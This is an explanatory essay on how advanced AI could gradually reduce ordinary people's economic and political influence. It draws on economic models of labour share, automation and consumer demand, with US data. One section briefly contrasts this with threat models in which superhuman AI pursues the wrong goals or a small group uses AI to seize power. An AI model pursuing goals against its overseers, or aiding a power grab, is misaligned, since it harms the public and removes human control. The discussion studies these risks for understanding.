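# How advanced AI could reduce the influence of ordinary people as voters and consumers, and how a society can act before the harm is felt

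## What gives ordinary people weight in an economy and a state

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. Ordinary people influence governments and markets partly through rights, such as the vote, and partly because firms and states depend on their work, taxes, spending and obedience. If AI came to supply most of what people now contribute, people could keep all these rights and still have less influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the idea at length, drawing on economics and political science that go back decades.

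A bus mechanic, for example, keeps a city's buses running, and because her employer would struggle to replace her quickly, she has some say over her pay, her hours and which vehicles she will pass as safe. Her purchases very slightly affect what shops stock and what manufacturers make. Her taxes help pay for the police and schools, so the government has a reason to want her healthy, skilled and in work. She could strike with her colleagues or refuse to fight if conscripted, and ministers planning a wage freeze or a war have to allow for both possibilities. Every few years she also votes, which gives her a tiny share in choosing who makes the law.

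A citizen's vote, like a legal right or a property title, gives her formal power, meaning influence that a rule grants directly. Election officials count her vote whether or not she has a job. Over her employer she has leverage, the influence people have because others need something they can withhold. Most of her influence as a taxpayer, and as a possible soldier or striker, is also leverage. Her influence as a consumer combines formal power and leverage. The law protects her right to spend her money as she pleases, but a shopkeeper caters to her taste only while she has money, and most people get their money from working.

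People can lose leverage without losing any legal rights. Suppose a strike by bus mechanics costs a city $400,000 a day (the figures are invented). If nobody else can do the repairs, ending the strike is worth up to $400,000 a day to the city. If a contractor with repair robots offers to do the same work for $50,000 a day, the strike can cost the city only $50,000 a day. The mechanics have then lost seven-eighths of their leverage, even though the city needs working buses as much as before.

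In a future where machines maintain the buses, the treasury relies on taxes from AI companies and the army uses autonomous vehicles, the same woman receives a state benefit and still votes. If the government decides to close the clinic in her district, she can vote against it at the next election, and she can sue if the closure broke the law. But she cannot strike, because nobody employs her, and refusing to pay tax would barely reduce government revenue. A sicker population no longer means less revenue or fewer recruits. Today the threat of all these losses strengthens her vote, and much of the dispute over gradual disempowerment is about how well a vote works without it.

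### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues make their case in six claims. AI researchers normally use "alignment" to mean that a single AI system does what people want. Here it also applies to social systems, so an economy or a state is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. This usage does not imply that today's systems are just or that they satisfy everybody. In plain terms, the claims are as follows.

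1. People live within large systems, chiefly the economy, the state and culture, which human action shapes and which shape people's future in turn. At present these systems give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
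3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both of those influences weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, as when a media company profits from addictive content. AI may pursue such rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a loss of influence in one can spread. A company with more economic power can use it to shape regulation, which then brings the company more economic power.
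6. If several systems drift at once, people could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps even to keep themselves alive. Kulveit and colleagues class this as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that people have influence because states and markets rely on their work. Someone could agree that they rely on it and still think that constitutions, elections and habit are what keep states and markets decent. On that view, a state could stop needing its citizens' labour and continue to serve them well.

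The argument also assumes that firms and governments will replace people with AI, and Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. A firm that insists on human oversight of its decisions may become less competitive than one that does not. A skilled worker takes years to train, while an operator can copy an AI system for the price of the computing. Employers owe minimum wages and social security contributions for people and nothing comparable for software. Once workers expect machines to take over a trade, fewer of them learn it, which makes the takeover more likely. Governments have rivals to keep up with, and some will also like the idea of officials who never form a faction or object on grounds of conscience.

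### Explicit control and implicit pull

Voting and consumer choice are forms of explicit control, in which people set out to change what an institution does. Kulveit and colleagues include boycotts, strikes, charitable donations and a preference for working in one industry over another in this category. People also have implicit influence because institutions rely on them, even when nobody is trying to exert it.

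Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee as an example. Farmers, agricultural scientists, shippers and baristas get it to the customer, mostly for reasons of their own, and the customer can pay because she also does work that somebody wants. Nobody designed this arrangement to benefit coffee drinkers. In the United States, most of what the economy produces is for households, and most of what it pays out goes to people for working. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. The labour share, the fraction of national income or output that goes to workers as wages and benefits, has stayed at around 60% for over a century on the series that Kulveit and colleagues use.

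Similar reasoning applies to states. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' reliance on their subjects for labour, taxes and military service pushed states to become more responsive. A government that needs an educated workforce and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights, whatever its leaders think of equality. The influence people have because the state needs them is easier to see in autocracies, where explicit controls such as voting are weak or missing. A dictator who falsifies an election can still be restrained by the need to find people willing to staff the secret police and by the risk of a coup or an uprising.

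The distinction between explicit and implicit does not quite match the one between formal power and leverage. A strike is explicit because the strikers intend to change something, but it works through leverage. When a ministry funds technical colleges because industry is short of welders, it is responding to leverage that no welder has tried to use. Automation could therefore weaken much explicit control as well as implicit influence. Voting is the main exception, at least on paper, because the right to vote does not depend on a person's usefulness.

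Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit influence people have because a state needs their work matters more than elections do. They add that its importance is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence". The claim is hard to test for the same reason. No country has yet run without its people's work, so researchers can study only partial cases, such as states funded mainly by oil.

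### Relative and absolute disempowerment

These losses vary greatly in severity. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. Suppose household spending doubles while the economy grows tenfold, and AI companies and their systems direct most of the rest into more computing infrastructure. If household spending began at 70% of the economy, it would fall to 14%. People would be twice as rich on average but have little say over most of what the economy builds. Because GDP and living standards would both look excellent, Kulveit and colleagues warn that prosperity could mask the change.

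Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms, however rich the economy. Competition for land and energy could cause this. If AI operators can earn more from a field or a megawatt than a farmer or a household can pay for it, prices rise, and people on fixed incomes may be unable to afford food and heating. This could happen even if entertainment and medical advice cost almost nothing. Kulveit and colleagues present relative disempowerment as the milder scenario and absolute disempowerment as the more extreme one, but the definitions don't imply that the first leads to the second.

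### Where the concern comes from, and what it is not

Economists came to the subject by studying wages. In work from 2018 that Kulveit and colleagues rely on, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz wrote about "worker-replacing technological change". Earlier machines mostly took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complicated ones. If an AI can do the complicated tasks too, people have no obvious work to move into.

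The political scientist Margaret Levi studied why citizens mostly pay their taxes without constant coercion. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani described how states that live on oil revenue can be more independent of their citizens. Some writers on AI now extend this pattern to machine-generated wealth and call it the "intelligence curse". Kulveit and colleagues combined these ideas, and also wrote a version as a position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. By October 2026, the idea had reached general news audiences through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

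Better-known accounts of AI catastrophe describe something much faster. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which gives the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI will surpass human ability, that systems far beyond it would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that we should expect human extinction if we build them with anything like present methods. That danger comes from the goals of particular AI systems. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, because the problem is what owners have reason to ask for.

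In a planned coup, a small group, perhaps a head of government or the executives of an AI company, would deliberately use AI to seize power, and would need fewer soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any plot, as firms buy cheaper labour, states try to match their rivals, and lonely people find an AI companion more patient than their friends. The two dangers are related, since a state that already needs few of its people would be easier to seize.

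### How much paid work AI can do now

How soon any of this could matter depends on how much human work AI can replace. The extreme case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do all or nearly all economically valuable work. Some authors define AGI less strictly. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires only that an AI match most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as Mollick points out, most actual jobs. By this standard, Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, "almost" AGI.

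*Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, measures paid work more directly. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish, and its score is the percentage of projects it completes to the standard a client would expect from a human professional. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the 240 projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, or about $23 an hour.

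In October 2025 the best agent managed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Four months later Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considered this the most important of the new model's scores. Better models may not account for all of the rise since 2025, because the July tests also used stronger scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a long task.

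Most jobs, unlike freelance projects, have no written brief or clear end. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch applies to people. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, concluded that AI could not yet automate the group's work. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra along with four other models and found that none met the standard for an Epoch employee.

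So the model can finish about two-fifths of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard, but it still falls short as a member of staff at a small research organisation. Both tests also cover only work that people do on computers. AI is further behind in physical work, though it is improving there too. In a passage of the Anthropic announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, robots controlled by Fable 5.2 solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap, which are simpler tasks than the bus mechanic's work.

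## How automation could shrink workers' share of income

Much of ordinary people's influence depends on their wages. Machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries, yet workers in rich economies still receive roughly half or more of all income. Anyone who expects AI to change this has to explain why earlier machines did not.

### Why earlier machines left workers a large share

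When a power loom replaced a hand weaver, the money that had paid the weaver went to the owner of the loom. If nothing else had happened, each new machine would have cut the labour share a little further. But cheaper cloth sold in larger quantities, and people were still needed to mind the looms, cut the cloth, sell it and keep the accounts. The machines made these people more productive, and factory owners had to compete for them. Growth also created new tasks, such as typing, taking X-rays and writing software, which went to people because no machine could do them.

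The effect of cheaper machines on workers' share of income depends on how many more machines firms use in response. Suppose a firm spends $60 on wages for every $40 on machines, and machines become half as expensive relative to workers. If the firm then uses twice as many machines per worker, it still spends $40 on them for every $60 of wages, and the labour share stays at 60%. If it uses four times as many, it spends $80 on them for every $60 of wages, and the labour share drops to 43%. Joel Prakken, in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), recalls learning as a student that the labour share was constant, as in the first case. He expects AI agents to change that because they are near-perfect substitutes for workers in some occupations.

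Economic growth may keep creating new tasks, but employers could also give those to AI as soon as they appear.

### An economy that runs on computing power

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out where this leads in the long run. He discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power, or compute, including physical work, which computers do by controlling machines. He also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

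For each kind of work, the amount that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute devoted to that work, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. Before AGI, α is infinite for work that only people can do. AGI makes it finite for everything, though it may still be very large. Restrepo includes even therapy. He argues that a tireless system with the skill of the world's best therapists could make up for the missing human touch, at a high cost in compute.

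Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing unless the supply of that work grows too or its value rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include feeding people, producing energy and maintaining infrastructure. Other work, perhaps arts and crafts or hospitality, is supplementary, meaning people value it but the economy could keep growing even if the amount of it stayed fixed.

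In the long run, AI takes on all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and only supplementary work can remain purely human. Compute keeps growing and the number of people does not, so a bottleneck that depended on people alone would hold back everything else. It is therefore worth using compute there too, even if people are relatively better at that work and the theory of trade might seem to predict that they would specialise in it.

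From then on, the contributions of compute and labour simply add up. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output is

Y = A(Q + C)

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, C is the compute it would take to replace everybody's work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Employers pay a worker the value of the compute she saves them. Supplementary work that AI leaves alone pays less than this, because at any higher wage it would be worth automating.

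As a hypothetical example, suppose a unit of compute produces $1 of output, and it takes 30 units to replace an hour of human work. An hour of work then pays $30. If workers offer 100 hours in total, growth in compute has the following effect.

| Compute (units) | Total output | Hourly wage | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4,000 | $30 | $3,000 | 75% |
| 27,000 | $30,000 | $30 | $3,000 | 10% |
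| 297,000 | $300,000 | $30 | $3,000 | 1% |

No worker's pay falls here, yet the labour share tends to zero. Workers also lose leverage. Production today depends on both machines and workers, so if everybody stopped working, the economy would lose far more than the value of their wages. In Restrepo's long run it would lose exactly the value of their wages, which is 1% of output in the last row. His title refers to this result, that people could stop working and "we would not be missed".

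The world is a long way from that limit. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21 in early 2023, equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The comparison is crude, since AI may need much less compute than a brain for some tasks and much more for others. But the long-run ceiling he cites is 10^54 operations a second, and the brainpower of eight billion people is negligible by comparison.

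### Higher wages, smaller share

Wages can rise while the labour share falls. Restrepo shows that total wages in his model never drop below their level before AGI. Workers could in principle set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much as a group. If AI also does scientific research, better technology increases the output from each unit of compute, and wages rise as technology improves. If compute grows by 20% a year and technology by 10%, then in the long run output grows by about 30% a year and wages by about 10%. Pay then doubles about every seven years, while the labour share falls towards zero.

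This guarantee covers only total wages, so some workers can lose badly while others gain. It also depends on labour and compute being the only scarce inputs. If AI companies outbid everybody else for land and energy, workers could not carry on as before. Restrepo expects AGI to expand the supply of both, and he points out that the total of wages and returns to land would still rise, but that would do little for people who own no land. The model also leaves out the sales that firms lose when laid-off workers spend less.

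How abruptly automation affects workers depends on what limits AI. If compute is scarce, firms automate tasks gradually as compute becomes cheap enough, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful but know-how is scarce, firms adopt each breakthrough at once. When a breakthrough automates the last task that only a particular group of workers could do, their pay falls suddenly to the cost of the compute that can replace them. In either case, most income ends up with the owners of compute unless governments redistribute it, for instance through a public wealth fund.

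Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation. Work today is already partly automated, and moving from there to full automation could leave people worse off. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over mainly the most expert parts of a job. Restrepo's proof also assumes that workers are paid what their work is worth, but the owners of AI companies might gain enough political power to pay them less.

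They also question the assumption that doubling every kind of work doubles what people get out of the economy. Rare earth minerals could run short no matter how much compute there is. People also change what they buy as they get richer, have enough of some things, and want others only because their neighbours lack them. They doubt that compute could ever replace athletes, since spectators care about human struggle. But they add that this would not preserve workers' share of income, because growth can continue without more people once AI does enough tasks.

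Thompson and colleagues' remaining doubts are about timing. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance slowed from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, though the specialised chips that AI uses have improved faster. They cite a computer vision study which estimated that people would remain cheaper than AI at many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. Since they wrote this in October 2025, AI agents have become far better at paid freelance work. That weakens arguments based on what AI cannot do, but how much AI will cost is still uncertain.

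### Would people still pay for people?

In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Philip Trammell observes that workers' share of income falls towards zero in every standard economic model once automation is advanced enough. He then shows how even a mild preference for human work could prevent this. When people buy "human-intrinsic" goods, such as concerts, they are paying partly for the person who provides them. Restrepo's model excludes such goods by assuming that enough compute can replace any kind of work.

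Trammell imagines consumers whose satisfaction, u, depends on machine-made goods, K, and human services, L:

u = 10(1 − e^-K) + (1 − e^-L)

These consumers are not especially fond of human services. An unlimited supply of them adds only 1 unit of satisfaction, against 10 for an unlimited supply of machine-made goods. But people tire of both. The value of one more unit is 10e^-K for machine-made goods and e^-L for human services, and market prices settle in proportion to these values. Multiplying each price by the quantity sold gives the labour share:

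L·e^-L / (L·e^-L + 10K·e^-K)

The number of machines can grow, but each person can work only so many hours. If L stays at 1 while K grows, spending changes as follows.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on human services | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 2 | 2.71 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

In Trammell's example, the labour share starts at 100% when there are no machines, falls to about 9% at K = 1, and then recovers. By K = 10, machine-made goods are so plentiful that they cost almost nothing, and people spend nearly all their money on each other's services. A falling labour share in the early years of AI would therefore be consistent with both Trammell's example and Restrepo's model.

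Trammell still expects workers' share to end up low. One reason is that minerals, natural beaches, cleared flight paths and patented products stay scarce along with labour, and spending could go to their owners. In the United States, mining makes up 1.2% of GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%.

Competition between rivals could also absorb a lot of money. An army's value depends on how strong it is compared with the enemy's, and the same is true of a legal team or an advertising campaign. If every country doubles its stock of military drones, each still has as much reason to want more. This kind of spending could grow as fast as the economy, and most of it would go on machines.

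Human services also take up the customer's time. Today someone might spend an evening listening to a local band. If AI can offer something far better to do that evening, they give up more by going to hear the band, even if the band plays for free. Trammell expresses this with a second formula, u = (1 − L)·N(1 − e^-K) + L, where L is now the fraction of time that people spend on human services and N is the quality of the machine-made alternatives. Once N(1 − e^-K) is greater than 1, people are happiest spending no time on human services.

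Finally, AI can invent new products, so people may never have enough of what machines make. Trammell compares human work to the original Coca-Cola, which has a devoted following and whose maker can limit its supply. Its share of American soda sales still fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as rivals introduced alternatives.

The argument about time seems the hardest to answer, because it applies even to people who enjoy human services. But all these arguments rest on guesses about tastes in a world nobody has seen, and Trammell grants that the preference for human services may last. Even then, most workers might gain little, because a few star entertainers could earn most of the wages while everyone else's pay became a tiny part of the economy.

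### What has happened to the share in the United States

The US labour share has already fallen a long way. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. In September 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.8% for the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In November the bureau reported a further fall to 53.0% in the third quarter, also a record low. It had revised its earlier figures upwards, and the revised index implies a share of about 53.4% for the second quarter.

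The November release also contains a small, actual example of pay rising while workers' share of income falls. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay and benefits rose by 1.0% after inflation, but output per hour rose by 2.1%.

Most of the decline came too early for AI to explain it. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures published some years ago show the share dropping below 60% in 2005 and reaching 56.0% in late 2011. So about eight of the eleven percentage points lost since 2000 were gone more than a decade before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010.

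Economists disagree about the causes. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record their income. GDN Online adds the move of well-paid factory jobs overseas. Businesses record income differently because American tax law encourages some owners, such as doctors and consultants, to take their pay as profit. Jared Bernstein, who advised President Biden, reports in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* (2026) that Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the decline in workers' share to this. Bernstein thinks the rest reflects a real loss of bargaining power, and finds it unusual that the share has kept falling while unemployment is low.

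AI may have contributed to the latest fall, but there is little evidence that it did. In *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the recent productivity gains mostly to a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and investment. The Hiring Lab similarly found that AI has not yet made companies much more efficient, despite their heavy spending on it.

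Prakken goes further and finds no fall since ChatGPT appeared. He excludes tariffs and sales taxes from output because neither workers nor owners receive them, whereas the bureau includes them. Suppose that out of $100 of output, workers get $54, owners get $36 and the government collects $10 in such taxes. The labour share is then 54% by the bureau's method and 60% by Prakken's. If new tariffs add $3 to prices and nobody's income changes, the bureau's figure drops to about 52% while Prakken's stays the same. The difference matters because US tariff revenue has surged. On Prakken's measure, the share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022 and had not fallen further by the first quarter of 2026, when his data end. The bureau's figure has dropped by about another point since then.

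Kulveit and colleagues could describe the labour share as stable at around 60% because they used a different series, covering more than a century. Estimates depend heavily on what a series counts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' main figure covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of GDP. In a separate annual series from the bureau's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025) data, the share was 67.8% in 1987 and 67.7% in 2000. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses the Commerce Department's measure of pay and benefits as a fraction of all domestic income. A drop of several points near the end of a century-long series can also look small. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr as saying that the share stayed between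 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. It is therefore fair to call the share stable in the late twentieth century, but not since.

None of these measures shows how labour income is distributed among workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* points out that a chief executive's pay counts as labour income just as a cleaner's does.

### Jobs so far

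National employment figures do not show AI replacing people on a large scale. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, 2026, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*). The country has more than 150 million jobs, so a cut of 6,000 is tiny.

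There are some warning signs. The labour force shrank by a million over the year, and people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed, so a low unemployment rate could hide some displacement. Hourly wages rose by 3% while prices rose by 3.7%. But Rainey quotes an economist who called the same report "awesomely strong" because almost everybody who wants a job has one. Investment in AI is also creating work for now, and it helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

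In a February speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) said that the job market was stabilising after a slowdown. According to investingLive's summary of the speech, he found little evidence so far that AI was raising unemployment. In a July speech on the Federal Reserve (2026) website, he still discussed displacement as a possibility. However, national totals could easily miss a drop in hiring in a few exposed occupations.

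Unemployment may also be a poor warning sign, because a country could have full employment while its workers lost most of their economic influence. In the long run of Restrepo's model, everyone can have a job because wages adjust to the cost of compute, but labour's share of income still goes to zero.

### Office work and the spread of democracy

Which jobs AI takes over also matters. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, divides workers by how they worked during the covid-19 pandemic. "Networkers" could work from home, receiving information over the internet, applying their knowledge and sending out the results. "Caretakers", such as bus mechanics, had to work in person. Many networkers had well-paid jobs guiding the decisions of large organisations. AI can also learn their work most easily, because it leaves a digital record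 of how experts responded to each problem.

Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, thinks that earlier technology had the opposite effect. Motors replaced human muscle, but electric communication carried information quickly over long distances, and large organisations needed many more people to process it. A literate middle class grew to do this work. Myerson suggests that this class may have helped democracy to spread in the twentieth century.

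AI could reverse the trend by pushing people out of offices and back towards caretaking. If administration needs fewer paid staff, companies and government departments can grow while fewer people direct them. Myerson also expects employers to invest less in training people, since skilled employees can demand higher pay, unlike AI systems. He proposes taxing AI to subsidise education.

The first part of this argument fits what AI can do today, since AI is much more advanced at computer work than at physical work. The link to democracy is more speculative. Wars, the end of colonial rule and mass movements of manual workers also helped democracy spread, and it is hard to tell how much office jobs added. Myerson himself calls current predictions about AI's social effects informed speculation.

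David Autor, an economist at MIT, sees a more hopeful possibility. In *How AI Could Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, he argues that AI could restore middle-class jobs by helping people with less training do work that now requires an elite expert. He presents this as something good use of AI could achieve, not as a forecast. It also requires employers to keep wanting a person in the job, and they will have less reason to as AI gets better at doing the expert's work alone.

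## What happens to consumers when wages no longer carry income

Most households buy things with their wages. If wages shrink to a small part of national income, what happens to the economy depends on what the people who receive the rest want to buy. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. The workers spend everything they earn. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. When self-operating nets take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves, and they may be better off because fish is now cheap. Then a machine takes over the coconut harvest too. The workers earn nothing and buy nothing, and the owners still want only 200 items a day between them, so machines that could produce 10,000 stand mostly idle.

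This island's economy shrinks because it lacks buyers. If the owners also wanted yachts, the machines could build them and the economy could keep growing. The workers would go hungry in both cases. Warnings about AI often conflate these two outcomes, but an economy can hardly collapse from a lack of customers while booming by serving different ones.

"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a widely read February 2026 essay by James Van Geelen of Citrini Research and the entrepreneur Alap Shah, describes a future in which office workers lose their jobs while the owners of computing power grow rich (Brady, 2026, in *Fortune*). It calls the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replies that all output is income to someone. If workers' share of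 income fell from 56% to 46%, the other ten points would go to owners, who would spend some and save the rest, and their savings would finance investment. This is a good answer to the claim that the money would vanish, but the people who used to earn it would still have lost that income.

### A model of too many layoffs

A shortage of buyers could still arise if each firm ignores the harm its layoffs do to other firms' sales. The economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas published a model of this in March 2026. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps everything it saves on her wage. She then spends less, but most of the lost sales would have gone to the firm's rivals, a harm known as a demand externality.

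In the model, N identical firms share an industry's sales equally. A firm saves s on each task it automates, which is the worker's wage minus the cost of the AI. The industry's total sales fall by l, so the firm itself loses only l/N. Firms also have to fit AI into their operations, and this gets harder as they automate more. If a firm has already automated a fraction α of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs kα. The firm stops when that cost has used up its private gain:

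s − l/N = kα, so α = (s − l/N)/k

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss of sales, and would stop at

α = (s − l)/k

Firms therefore automate too much by l(1 − 1/N)/k, even judged only by their combined profits. Knowing this does not help any of them, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. A firm that holds back alone still loses sales when other firms lay off its customers.

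Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3 per task, so s = 0.7. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their old wage through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income in this industry. Each automated task then lowers workers' income by 0.7 and the industry's sales by half that amount, so l = 0.35. Let k = 1. With five firms, each bears only a fifth of the lost sales, or 0.07 per task, and automates 63% of its tasks, when 35% would be best for them jointly. Workers' total income falls by 44%, compared with about 25% if the firms automated 35% of tasks.

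The gap depends on the number of firms:

| Firms | Tasks automated | Extra profit per task, compared with no automation | Tax per automated task that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 | 0 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 | 0.175 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.022 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 68% | 0.006 | 0.33 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 0.35 |

A monopolist gets the best result for owners because all the lost customers are its own. Five competing firms still gain from automating, but only about a third as much as they could have, and with very many firms the gain disappears.

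With other numbers, owners can end up worse off than they would have been without AI. Suppose AI costs nothing to install and saves 0.3 per task, but each automated task reduces total sales by 0.5, split equally among five firms. A firm that automates one task gains 0.2, because it saves 0.3 and loses only 0.1 in sales. But if all five automate one task, each loses 0.5 in sales and ends up 0.2 worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off.

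### Six remedies

Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies by whether they close this gap. The figures below apply their formulas to the example with five firms.

| Policy | Effect | Closes the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | If laid-off workers recover 65% of their wage instead of 30%, the gap halves to 14 points | Partly |
| Shares for workers | Even if workers receive all the profits, firms automate 58% | Partly |
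| Agreement between firms | If four firms keep to a pact they automate 42%, while the fifth stays at 63% | No |
| Universal basic income | None | No |
| Tax on profits | None | No |
| Tax of 0.28 on each automated task | Firms automate 35% | Yes |

A profit tax fails because a firm that keeps 75% of its profit still makes the most money by automating 63% of its tasks. A universal basic income fails for a similar reason. Everybody gets the same payment whether or not they have a job, so it raises the industry's sales by a constant amount but doesn't change what a firm gains from the next layoff. It might widen the gap, because higher sales attract new firms. Falk and Tsoukalas still think it would help protect living standards.

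Retraining works differently because it also raises the amount of automation that is good for everyone. The more of their income laid-off workers recover, the closer that amount comes to what firms choose. If they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. Falk and Tsoukalas doubt this will happen soon, because workers who lost their jobs in past mass layoffs suffered large and lasting drops in earnings.

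The tax works because it charges a firm for the sales its rivals lose when it automates. A government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later. In practice, the tax authority would have to measure how much each firm automates, and firms might move the work abroad. If AI did more work per task than a person, the rate would also have to be above 0.28, because firms would then automate to take market share from each other as well as to cut costs.

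### How much depends on the assumptions

In the basic model, owners don't spend their profits in the industry. If they spent half of them there, the five firms would automate 58% of their tasks. If they spent 90%, the firms would automate 45%. The gap narrows considerably when owners spend more of their profits in the industry, but it closes completely only if they spend all of them there.

The basic model also keeps wages fixed, but in practice layoffs should push wages down and make workers cheaper to keep. If the wage fell to 0.6, firms would still automate 26% of tasks, 17 points more than the 9% that would be best for them jointly. This excess disappears only as the wage approaches the cost of the AI, and by then workers have little money to spend.

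The assumption of a single industry is harder to judge. Falk and Tsoukalas consider it cautious, since layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. But money that leaves one industry can be spent in another. Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, points out that people who save money thanks to AI might take more holidays, renovate their homes or send their children to summer camp for longer, all of which create jobs, though not necessarily where AI destroyed them. Albrecht makes a related argument that when a service gets cheaper, its customers buy more of it or of something else. Barro and Albrecht were answering the Citrini essay, but their arguments apply here too. The layoff model adds up flows of money, and Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that it understates what consumers gain when a dollar buys more.

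They also propose testing their mechanism by looking for an industry in which mass layoffs coincided with falling profits. This would be strong evidence because cheaper technology normally raises profits. They suggest looking at customer support, where thousands of firms are replacing staff at once. They say layoffs are not yet large enough to make the effect easy to detect, and may never be if new jobs appear fast enough.

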